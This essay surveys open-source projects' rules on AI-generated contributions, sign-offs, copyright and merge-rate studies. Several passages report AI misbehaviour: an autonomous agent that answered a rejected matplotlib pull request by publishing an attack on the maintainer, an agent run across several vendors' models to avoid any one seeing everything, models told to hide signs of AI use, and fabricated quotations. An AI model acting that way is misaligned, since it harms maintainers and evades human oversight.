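QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, was a standard example of a ban on AI-generated code until December 2026. From June 2025 it declined any contribution that its maintainers knew or suspected was AI-generated, because contributors couldn't credibly sign off on code whose copyright status was unclear. In *docs*, the patch that introduced the ban, Berrangé argued that it was best to start strict and relax later.

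In May 2026, Bonzini (2026, *docs/devel*) proposed relaxing QEMU's blanket ban on AI-assisted contributions. He wrote that the ban had been easy to maintain while models' output was rarely usable, but became harder to justify as the tools improved. Projects that accepted AI-assisted work had also avoided serious legal trouble so far. He would allow AI for mechanical changes, bug fixes of at most 20 lines, documentation and tests. QEMU could easily remove any of these if they turned out to contain somebody's copyrighted code, and the limits would keep the amount of review manageable. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand.

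Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, objected to that last exception. He argued that a maintainer who doesn't mind the extra work could waive the limit if its purpose is to spare maintainers work, but not if its purpose is to limit the damage from copied code, because the whole project has an interest in that. This seems right, and other projects should also decide who may grant an exception based on what the rule is for.

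QEMU then replaced its ban in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit some AI-generated code if they label it and take responsibility for it, but they must still write their own messages to maintainers. The developers postponed a decision on large changes because they had not reached a consensus. For now, a contributor can submit an AI-written leap-day fix, but a new subsystem must be written by hand.

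Libreboot, a free replacement for the software that starts a computer, also dropped a total ban on AI code. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that since November the project has aimed to reduce AI-generated contributions, with exceptions when necessary. In October, the Linux kernel, which never had a ban, stopped requiring people to declare AI use, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

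Elsewhere the rules became stricter. In autumn 2026, a developer of QGIS, a mapping program, proposed a complete ban (nyalldawson, 2026, *Add QEP428*). Two hosting services also changed their terms, which bind maintainers as well as contributors because they determine which projects may use the service.

Members of Codeberg, a non-profit host, voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to exclude heavily AI-generated projects. OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026) quotes the new terms, which prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* explains that some projects with one developer and almost no users consume as much storage and testing time as the host's largest community projects. Meanwhile, the price of one type of drive Codeberg buys has risen from €700 to €3,700.

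The policy change at Codeberg did not ban AI-assisted pull requests. Codeberg's informal guidelines say the change is unlikely to affect projects with an active community, or maintainers who accept AI-written contributions without using LLMs heavily themselves. But they say that people who send AI-written work to projects that forbid it may no longer be welcome, which gives a small project's ban some backing from the host.

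SourceHut (2026), another host, went further with terms for new projects that, from 10 September, prohibit original content written with generative AI, including code, bug tickets and emails. Developers may still ask a model questions or have it review their work, as long as they write the code themselves. SourceHut mentions wasted computing time but says its reasons are mainly political and ethical, and that its biggest concern is the climate.

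A project's reasons for banning AI contributions affect how long the ban makes sense. If the reason is bad code, better models weaken the case. QEMU's reason was copyright, and Bonzini considered that concern unchanged. He still argued for relaxing the ban because more useful tools made the ban harder to justify and the legal risk looked smaller than before. SourceHut's objection to energy use would remain even if every AI-written patch were flawless. Data on defects can't settle whether SourceHut is right, because it isn't claiming that AI-written code needs a higher bar to be as good as human code.

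### Can a ban work if AI use is hard to detect?

People can ignore a ban. Nobody can tell from a patch that its author brainstormed with a chatbot, so Zig can enforce parts of its ban only if contributors are honest. Codeberg reports that some people tell their models to hide the signs of AI use. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) writes that low-quality AI bug reports to QEMU have become more plausible and harder to recognise over time. One account opened 120 seemingly valid reports within minutes. Such a burst is easy to notice, but a single report from the same tool might not be.

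A ban on AI use could lower the average quality of the remaining contributions if only honest people obey it. Suppose a project receives 1,000 contributions. Of these, 600 are handwritten, and 10% of those have a serious defect. Another 300 come from people who use AI and would obey a ban, and the last 100 come from people who would hide their AI use. Reviewers catch 70% of the defects in each group.

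If the 300 are careful (5% defective) and the 100 are careless (25%), a ban raises the residual risk from 3.2% to 4.0%. It reduces the number of defective changes merged from 30 to about 26, but the project also loses 285 sound ones. If the 300 are careless and the 100 careful, the ban lowers the residual risk from 4.7% to 3.0%. The ban's effect on residual risk therefore depends on whether careful or careless contributors obey it. Yang and colleagues did not test whether projects enforce their rules or whether the rules work, and they note that little is known about how often people comply even with disclosure rules.

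The people who obey these rules may not be the careful ones. Codeberg describes many low-effort AI contributions as well-meaning. A beginner who thinks a generated patch helps the project may stop after reading that it doesn't. Somebody who wants a merged PR to show employers has more reason to hide how they made it.

A ban can also hurt people who never used AI. Codeberg says that contributors who put real effort into analysing a problem are now accused of using an LLM. *Human Responsible* (2026), a template from AI Contribution Policies that projects can copy, lets maintainers close a contribution they believe is AI-generated without a detailed explanation, and apologises in advance for any mistakes. This saves maintainers time, but a person's own work can be rejected because of its style. Plausible, wordy prose now raises suspicion, so people who happen to write that way are probably hurt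 most.

Defenders of bans reply that catching violators was never the main purpose. In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, Petridis (2026) argues that such statements are meant to shape social norms. SourceHut explicitly takes this approach and won't use detection tools or search for hidden AI use. It compares the rule to its financial aid, which it gives without asking for proof of need. But if it discovers that someone has lied, it will suspend their account. A developer who plans to rely on the service for years therefore has a reason not to lie, even if they are unlikely to be caught.

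The reply is fairly convincing for people who care about their standing in a project, but much less so for throwaway accounts. Some evidence suggests a ban can influence even a well-funded team. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that belongs to Anthropic, maintains its own version of Zig and made its compilation four times faster with AI-assisted changes. Willison (2026) reports that Bun said it didn't plan to offer the changes to Zig because of the ban. He later linked to a Zig core contributor's explanation of why the project wouldn't accept that patch, so the ban may not have been the only obstacle. Still, the developers openly respected the rule when they could have tried to hide the code's origin.

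A ban also makes refusal quick, because a maintainer can close any PR that carries an agent's label and point to the rule. Without a ban, she has to find a fault in a polished 1,000-line PR or explain why the project doesn't want it. Yang and colleagues count quick refusal among the main benefits of exclusion, because maintainers don't have to argue the same question in every review. The rule also works without a detection tool for the many agent PRs that are disclosed. However, it gives submitters a reason to remove the label, and it excludes good labelled work along with the bad.

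Projects could get much of the same benefit from a rule that doesn't mention AI, such as a limit on the size of unsolicited PRs. Maintainers can check the size themselves, and the rule would have stopped the 19,000-line Node.js PR regardless of who wrote it. But a size limit wouldn't satisfy a project that objects to AI itself.

Milder rules are also hard to police, since contributors can hide AI use from a disclosure rule as easily as from a ban, though they have less to gain. When a rule sets a threshold, even honest people may not know whether they comply. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains in *Codeberg divides* that he couldn't say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written, and suggests a harsher line would probably be better than a vague one. Hora and Robbes found the same vagueness in disclosure rules that apply only to "significant" or "meaningful" AI use.

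*Human Responsible* avoids the problem for code by letting contributors use whatever tools they like on their own machines. The template even forbids notes about AI in a submission. But contributors must write every message themselves, reproduce the bug they claim to fix, and be able to explain the code line by line. A maintainer can test that last requirement by asking a question about the code, although she can't be sure that the contributor wrote the answer.

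## Who answers for AI-written work

Most projects with an AI policy want a person to take responsibility for AI-written work. Open-source projects already had the sign-off before coding models existed, but it covers only the right to submit code. AI policies add duties such as reading the code and being able to explain it.

### What a sign-off certifies

Most sign-offs attest to the four short clauses of the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, each developer makes this certification individually when contributing, typically in the same email or commit message as the code.

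Suppose the contributor with the leap-day fix sends it to a project that uses the DCO. She first works out where each part of her code came from, then checks that one of the DCO's first three clauses is true of it. She adds a "Signed-off-by" line with her name and email address to the commit message. If a maintainer passes the patch on to a more senior one, he adds his own line. The project then has a list of people who vouched for the code's origin.

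The table paraphrases those three clauses from OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, an email program's copy of the text.

| Clause | What the contributor certifies | Does it fit a model's output? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence | Probably, if they shaped or edited it; doubtful if they only wrote a short prompt |
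| (b) | It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and they have the right to submit it | Only if they know which earlier work it builds on |
| (c) | Another person who certified the code gave it to them, and they haven't changed it | No, because a model isn't a person who can certify anything |

In the fourth clause, the contributor agrees that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off. None of the clauses mentions quality, so someone can truthfully sign off code that returns the wrong date.

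This certification is a promise about legal rights. A model can't make that promise because it has no rights in the code to license and nobody can hold the model to it. A model also usually can't tell where its output came from. A coding agent could easily add the certification line with its user's name, but then nobody would have considered whether it was true.

### The Linux kernel's rules

As of November 2026, the Linux kernel's rules in *AI Coding Assistants* bar AI agents from adding sign-offs. The person who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An assistant may find a bug and write a fix, but it "must never send anything itself".

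When an assistant finds a bug, the same rules require it to try to write a reproducer, which is a test or small program that triggers the bug, unless the bug is trivial. It must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise, it must write a fix, test it, and state anything it couldn't build or test. The kernel's developers added these steps because maintainers were wasting time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A person who notices a crash can generally report it without fixing it, so the developers require more when AI does the work. But the extra work takes little effort if they are right that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it.

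The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* cover any tool that produced a meaningful part of a patch, but not spelling correction, autocomplete or mechanical renaming. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested it. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. Each maintainer then decides how to respond, so the kernel has no single position on whether AI-written patches face the same bar as human-written ones. A maintainer in one part of the kernel may treat the patch like any other, while one elsewhere may ask for extra testing, review it after human-written work or reject it outright.

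These rules came out of a debate in 2025. Kees Cook, a kernel developer, called any ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", according to LWN, a Linux news site. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that another developer, Sasha Levin, pushed for a documented consensus at the 2025 Maintainers Summit. The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that people should disclose the tools they used.

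Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, didn't want the rules to single out AI. In *Documentation*, a mailing-list thread, Torvalds (2025) pointed out that developers had long used programs to make mechanical edits and included the script in the commit message. He saw a prompt as another kind of script. He accepted that AI's results could be much more subtle, but didn't think the issue was new.

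One weakness of the comparison with scripts is that the same prompt can produce different code on different runs. A script that replaces one word with another does the same thing every time, so a reviewer can read one line of script instead of a thousand edits, but reading a prompt doesn't save her that work.

Another kernel developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, argued that calling models "just another tool" assumes the kernel is immune to AI slop, maintainers' term for low-value AI-generated submissions. Torvalds replied that there was no point discussing slop in the documentation, which "is for good actors", because the people who send it won't label their patches. Stoakes (2026), in *Documentation*, defended his view by objecting that no earlier tool had let people send complete patches while knowing almost nothing about the code. A label can't stop people who send slop, as Torvalds says, but Stoakes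 is right that a working patch is now weaker evidence that its sender understands the code.

The first version of *AI Coding Assistants*, which came with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. In July, the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag. He argued, in the message that Pinchart (2026) answered in *Documentation*, that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, explained in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread that he wanted to know when a patch came from a model so that he could review it accordingly.

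In a *coding-assistants* patch, Brauner (2026) proposed, as a compromise, recording that a model was used but not which one. According to a note sent with the patch, at least one maintainer was already deleting the disclosure tags before applying patches. By September, the tag requested in the Linux kernel documentation was just "Assisted-by: LLM".

In October, Levin himself proposed removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits he counted for Linux 7.3 had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, and by early November the tag had disappeared from the documentation.

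The kernel project dropped its standard disclosure label, which programs could check for and which stayed in the code's permanent history, but maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. Linuxiac reports that the proposal left the guidelines on tool-generated content unchanged. Contributors can give this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

### LLVM's test of understanding

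LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop". They must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. They should be confident that the work deserves a maintainer's time and be able to answer questions about it during review. LLVM advises newcomers, who are likely to be less confident, to start with small changes that they can fully understand.

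The rule exists because review takes maintainers' time. If someone sends a model's output without reading it, the maintainers have to do the first serious check themselves. LLVM calls such a contribution extractive because it takes more reviewer time than it is worth to the project. The same patch could be extractive or welcome depending on how thoroughly its submitter had already checked it.

*Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2025), an earlier draft of the policy, applied the word "extractive" more widely. A maintainer could call a contribution extractive if the submitter had generated it with a tool, or if it needed significant revision. The maintainer would then ask in a standard reply why the change was worth reviewing, add a label, and stop engaging. This would have protected maintainers' time and covered poor handwritten code. But many first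 patches need significant revision, so a strict maintainer could have used the rule against the newcomers LLVM wants to teach.

Whether LLVM set a higher bar for AI depends on what contributors already did without being asked. Someone who typed a leap-day fix by hand had at least read it once and probably had some idea why it worked, so LLVM didn't need to require this. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* says the project had always received nuisance contributions and had managed without a formal rule until AI increased their number in 2025. Hansen (2026), in *Documentation*, similarly presented the kernel's guidelines on generated content as long-standing expectations, not new rules.

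This is mostly convincing. A contributor who couldn't explain a handwritten patch would also have had trouble getting it merged. But people sometimes pasted in code they only half understood from a website, and a maintainer who liked the result might never have asked about it. Projects now state this old expectation openly and may test it more often, so they demand stronger evidence of understanding even if the standard for the code is the same.

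One of LLVM's rules does treat AI differently. It forbids all contributors, including experienced ones, from using AI tools to fix issues labelled "good first issue". These bugs are rarely urgent, and LLVM keeps them so that newcomers can learn the code. A correct AI-written fix would solve the bug but take away a newcomer's chance to learn from it.

### What a contributor can know about copyright

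Copyright creates two problems for someone who signs off on a model's output, which may belong to nobody or to somebody else.

In the United States, AI-generated material has no copyright protection of its own. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes US Copyright Office guidance that people can claim copyright only in what they contributed themselves, which can include how they selected and arranged the AI-generated parts. Anyone registering such a work should identify the human contribution. LPAR acknowledges that the courts have not yet settled all of this.

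A lack of copyright doesn't make the sign-off false, since people can submit public-domain code to an open-source project without owning it. But missing copyright could weaken a licence like the kernel's, the GPL, which relies on copyright to make anyone who distributes a modified version share its source code. LPAR fears that if nobody can tell which parts AI wrote, nobody will be able to enforce the GPL, and companies will be able to make closed versions of Linux.

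That concern seems exaggerated. People wrote most of the kernel before coding models existed, and a company would have to replace all of that code to escape the licence. The cover letters also remain in public mailing-list archives, so some record of AI use survives. The concern is more serious for a new project that a model wrote almost entirely.

A model may also reproduce code from its training data. If a contributor unknowingly submits somebody else's code under the wrong licence, she has certified something untrue. Clause (b) of the DCO allows for mistakes about earlier work with the words "to the best of my knowledge", but clause (a), which most people who use AI would probably rely on, has no such wording.

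Torvalds replied that this is true of all code. When another developer, H. Peter Anvin, gave copyright as a reason to treat AI separately, Torvalds answered that copyright questions arise whether or not anyone used a tool. He mentioned several million lines of AMD graphics code in the kernel that must have been generated from hardware descriptions. The kernel's developers had asked AMD only for the usual sign-off, not for the tool or its source.

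But AMD is in a good position to know what went into those files. Someone who writes a function by hand also generally knows whether they copied it, even if they occasionally reproduce something they read years ago. A contributor who gets the function from a model usually can't find out what the model drew on. Reading the code carefully doesn't help much, because copied code looks like any other code. So even an honest and careful person's sign-off is weaker evidence of where the code came from when a model wrote it.

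The copyright risk depends largely on the size of the change. There are only a few sensible ways to test for a leap year, so a short fix carries little risk, whereas a 5,000-line driver could contain much of somebody's original work. For this reason, the 20-line limit that Bonzini proposed for AI-written bug fixes in QEMU makes sense.

A contributor who used a model can truthfully state which parts she wrote herself, that the tool's terms permit the use, and that she knows of no copied material in the contribution, though she can't rule it out. A certificate that asked for only those statements would give projects less assurance on paper, but contributors could sign it honestly.

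### Why projects refuse autonomous agents

When an autonomous agent submits a patch, no person carries out these duties. Even if the code is correct, nobody has considered whether the sign-off is true, and a year later there may be nobody to ask why the patch changed a date format. So the kernel and LLVM welcome AI-assisted work but require a person between the model and the maintainer.

In February 2026, matplotlib's maintainers found out what can happen without such a person. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a PR with a potential minor performance improvement, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Willison (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised the PR as AI-generated and closed it. The issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The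 agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh writes that closing the PR was routine, and that the agent responded with "an angry hit piece" that disparaged his character and tried to damage his reputation. He adds that a person who found the post might ask him what had happened, but he wonders what another AI agent would make of it.

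The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did. The operator did not explain why they left it running for six days after the attack.

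There was a person behind this agent, but the maintainers didn't know who and couldn't ask them to step in. People also attack maintainers who reject their work, and one incident doesn't show how often agents will. But a person has to spend time writing each attack, while an agent can research and publish one unsupervised. The case also shows a limit of equal treatment. The agent objected to being refused because it was an AI, but matplotlib had reserved the task for people, so better code would not have helped.

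A more serious incident followed in July, when a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute describes the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted.

### Does a named person check the work?

Under the Linux kernel's policy, humans "take the fall for mistakes", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*. A sign-off proves only that somebody accepted responsibility for the work, which they can do without checking it first.

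When 15% of AI-written changes to the invented project had a serious defect, ordinary review left a residual risk of 5.0%. If the submitters first read the changes and withdraw half of the defective ones, that risk falls to 2.6%, assuming that the maintainers still catch 70% of the remaining defective changes. Maintainers may catch fewer, because two people reading the same code often miss the same defects.

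A sign-off from someone who hasn't read the work can do harm. If maintainers trust it and read less closely, so that they catch only 50% of defects, the residual risk rises to 8.1%. Requiring a named human is therefore safe only if maintainers keep reviewing as closely as before until they know that person checks the work.

In Shambaugh's case, named people failed to check AI output. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an article about the incident in Ars Technica, a technology news site, that attributed invented quotations to him. He guessed that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotes and that nobody had verified them. Ars Technica later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. They appeared even though the site had identifiable writers and a reputation to lose. Accountability did mean that Shambaugh knew whom to ask for a correction, which he didn't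 know with the agent.

A case from October 2026 suggests that even a highly qualified submitter's checking and understanding can't replace review by somebody else. Torvalds posted kernel patches for which Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Slashdot reports that other developers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which parts of a program happen to run. Experts make such errors in handwritten code too, so this isn't evidence that AI made the patches worse.

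The kernel's sign-off rule has not kept poor AI-written work away from reviewers. One reviewer stepped down from memory-management duties over the time lost to AI slop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. The kernel's developers have since added checks that don't rely on the submitter. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that they run several AI models on each patch, partly so that one model's false findings stand out.

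Projects can also ask for proof that the submitter checked the work. A maintainer can run a reproducer for the leap-day bug before and after applying the fix, and learn something about the patch even if she doesn't trust the person who sent it. She still needs that person to explain choices the test doesn't cover, such as why the fix leaves an older date format alone.

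## How often AI contributions are accepted, and what disclosure changes

A project can promise to judge AI-written work like any other and still reject more of it. Acceptance rates are the most direct evidence of whether this happens. Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 pull requests (PRs) whose descriptions included the line "Generated with Claude Code" with 567 PRs that lacked the line and came from the same people, in the same 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code PRs and 91.0% of the others.

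This gap of about seven points could mean that AI work already faces a higher bar, but the two sets of PRs also differed in the type of work and in date. The same people submitted both sets to the same projects, so the gap can't be due to Claude Code users being newcomers or choosing stricter projects. Among the merged PRs that the researchers classified, 18.8% of the Claude Code PRs involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and 39.9% had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2%. Some of the human PRs were also older, because the researchers had to go back as far as April 2024 to find enough of them.

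The recorded reasons for rejection show little sign of prejudice, though most are missing. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code PRs, 59 closed without explanation. In 11 cases the team had chosen another solution, and five PRs existed only to trigger automated checks. Distrust of AI-written code was the stated reason for only one, which the contributor withdrew because of doubts about validating Claude's output. Watanabe and colleagues didn't classify the 51 rejected human PRs, so it isn't clear whether those closed for different reasons.

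### Why raw acceptance rates mislead

Most comparisons control for fewer factors than this one. Many use AIDev, a public collection of agent PRs from GitHub. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies of this dataset find agents' acceptance rates higher or lower than people's depending on which agents and projects they include and which thresholds they use.

Part of the reason is that acceptance rates differ widely between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 AIDev PRs from before August 2025. Average acceptance ranged from 45% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. Acceptance also varied by task. Projects merged 61% of Copilot's documentation changes but only 38% of its new features. Codex opened almost two thirds of the PRs, so any overall figure for AI in this sample mostly reflects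 Codex.

Codex's high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers liked its code. The developer whose account it uses can often merge its PRs without holding them to the bar a stranger would face. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that submitters had merged 77.5% of accepted agent PRs themselves, compared with 57.6% of accepted human PRs.

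Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected agent PRs by hand. In 35.7% of them, the agent had clearly failed, for example by breaking tests. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A low merge rate could therefore reflect bad code, prejudice or routine workflow reasons.

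### Silent and disclosed agents in infrastructure code

The largest study to separate disclosed from silent agent PRs looks at infrastructure as code, which means files describing the servers, networks and access rights that a tool such as Terraform sets up automatically. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 infrastructure-as-code PRs from 49,241 GitHub projects, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. They searched the PRs' metadata and then every commit for traces of agents, and separated out conventional bots, which mostly update a project's outside software.

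| Who opened or wrote the PR | PRs | Median lines changed | Merged | Gap to human PRs overall | Gap within the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (no agent trace found) | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – | – |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |
| Conventional bot | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | −27.1 points | −29.9 points |

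The last column compares agent PRs with human PRs in the same repository, adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month.

Barrak and colleagues separated bots from human contributors. Bots opened about a third of the PRs that would otherwise have counted as human, and projects often close a bot's update unmerged because a newer version has come out. With the bots included, the "human" merge rate would have been about 69%, and even disclosed agents would have seemed to do better than people.

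Silent agent PRs have the highest merge rate in the table, but within the same project they are merged slightly less often than human PRs. An invented example with two projects shows how both can be true.

| Project | Human PRs merged | Agent PRs merged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient project | 360 of 400 (90%) | 774 of 900 (86%) |
| Strict project | 420 of 600 (70%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Both together | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

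In the example, agents do four points worse than people in each project but six points better overall, because they send nine tenths of their PRs to the lenient project. The real data have the same pattern. Human PRs merged 86.2% of the time in projects that also had silent agent PRs, and 75.6% of the time elsewhere. People who use agents silently seem to work mostly in projects that accept most PRs, probably including many of their own projects.

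The within-project gap for silent agents may partly reflect the routine closing of stale or replaced PRs. When Barrak and colleagues excluded forks and demonstration projects and included at most 50 PRs of each kind from any one project, the gap shrank to 2.1 points, and much of it came from version upgrades. When they read ten refused silent upgrades, they found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. For fixes, new infrastructure and most other changes, silent agent PRs fared about as well as human ones.

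Disclosed agent PRs still merged 8.4 percentage points less often in this second sample. Their merge rate was lower for almost every kind of change, and adjusting for the kind of change did not alter the gap.

### Why disclosed agent PRs do worse

The gap could come from prejudice, since a maintainer who sees an agent's name might read the code more suspiciously or close the PR unread. But disclosed PRs may also differ from undisclosed ones in ways that would matter to an unprejudiced reviewer, for example if nobody checked the code before the agent submitted it.

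The figures for individual tools suggest that differences in supervision explain the gap in merge rates. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's PRs when a developer submitted the agent's commits, but 70.3% when the agent opened the PR itself. For Devin, the rates were 65.9% when a developer submitted the commits and 42.8% when the agent opened the PR, though only 88 of its PRs were silent. Claude's PRs merged at nearly the same rate whether silent (88.3%) or disclosed (89.8%). Disclosing Claude Code usually changes little besides the PR description, whereas disclosed Copilot and Devin PRs usually come from a bot account, perhaps before anyone has read the code.

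This is suggestive, but the rates aren't adjusted for differences between projects, which could hide a penalty for disclosing Claude just as they hid the silent agents' gap. Developers also choose which of an agent's commits to submit under their own names, and presumably leave out the worst.

Direct evidence of prejudice is scarce. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused agent PRs, half of them undisclosed. Only four were explicitly closed because an agent had done the work, and all four had been disclosed. But no reason was available for 27, and a maintainer who dislikes AI may well close a PR without saying so. Across the whole second sample, they estimate that about three quarters of refused disclosed PRs had no clear reason for closure, compared with 42% of refused human PRs.

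If disclosed agent PRs were as good as human ones, the gap would be stronger evidence of a higher bar. Barrak and colleagues compared one aspect of quality, "sustainability smells", which are choices that may waste resources or make a system harder to maintain, such as oversized servers or logs that nobody deletes. They paired each agent PR with the human PR closest in time from the same project, and kept the 2,645 pairs in which both changed Terraform files for Amazon's cloud. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of the pairs and people in 10.3%.

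This is good evidence that agents weren't more careless about these particular choices. But most of the flaws were of one kind, a missing shared record of what Terraform has set up, and the study didn't test whether the changes worked or were secure. Some of the flaws weren't mistakes, since a quarter of those the researchers confirmed by hand came with a stated justification.

The comparison is also weakest for disclosed agents, the group with the large acceptance gap. Only 351 pairs included one, and in those the agent introduced a flaw 15.1% of the time and the person 13.1%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

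Silent PRs aren't a perfect comparison group either, because their commits still carry traces of the agent. If some reviewers noticed these and objected, prejudice has already lowered the silent PRs' merge rate somewhat. The human group must also contain PRs that agents wrote without leaving a trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### The same code under different labels

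Experiments can isolate the effect of disclosing AI use by showing people identical code. Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, but their ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly, as Dataconomy reports.

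A later experiment found no such penalty. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code in late 2025. For each review, they randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author had a junior or senior title. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author, and the results rule out a competence penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. A junior title lowered both ratings.

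Familiarity with AI could explain why the two experiments disagree. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues note that in the earlier experiment, the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, and adopters imposed almost none. This explanation seems plausible, but they didn't check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure. Any who missed it would have made a real penalty look smaller.

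In both experiments, a human engineer had used AI as a tool, and participants did not decide whether to merge a stranger's work, so neither quite matches a maintainer's situation. Butler and colleagues cite an older brain-imaging study in which engineers more often rejected patches labeled as machine-written. The machine supposedly worked alone, so the study is closer to the case of an autonomous agent, but it predates language models. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether approval decisions differ between human and AI work.

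Labelling code as AI-generated can change how people review it, even if it doesn't change their verdict. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they read human-written code from before October 2021. Some sections carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at these sections for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, although 20 of them said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Their eye movements suggested that they read both equally thoroughly. The researchers didn't measure how many defects people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time improved the review.

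A project could therefore hold all code to the same standard and still unintentionally review work labelled as AI-generated more closely. Contributors might then wait longer or face more questions. In this experiment the label was false, so reviewers spent the extra time on human-written code.

### Where agent PRs get stuck

Another way to look for a higher bar is to follow PRs through each step of review. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,059 agent PRs and 953 human PRs opened in five projects between January and June 2025. Almost all the agent PRs came from Devin.

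| Step | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Received a review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| Received approval from another account | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if another account had approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if no other account had approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Once somebody else had approved a PR, who wrote it had almost no effect on whether it merged. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds, because approval usually determines whether a PR merges. If reviewers were prejudiced against Devin, they would withhold approval, and the few PRs they did approve would still merge at the normal rate.

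The fourth row accounts for much of the overall gap. Of the human PRs that nobody else had approved, 61% were merged, 88% of them by their own authors. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data, 152 of 162 human PRs merged, although other people had approved only 17. Devin couldn't merge its own PRs. Counting only merges by somebody other than the author, agents did about as well as people. The people faced a lower bar than the agents in this respect, but the projects had set it for trusted colleagues, and it wouldn't have applied to a human stranger either.

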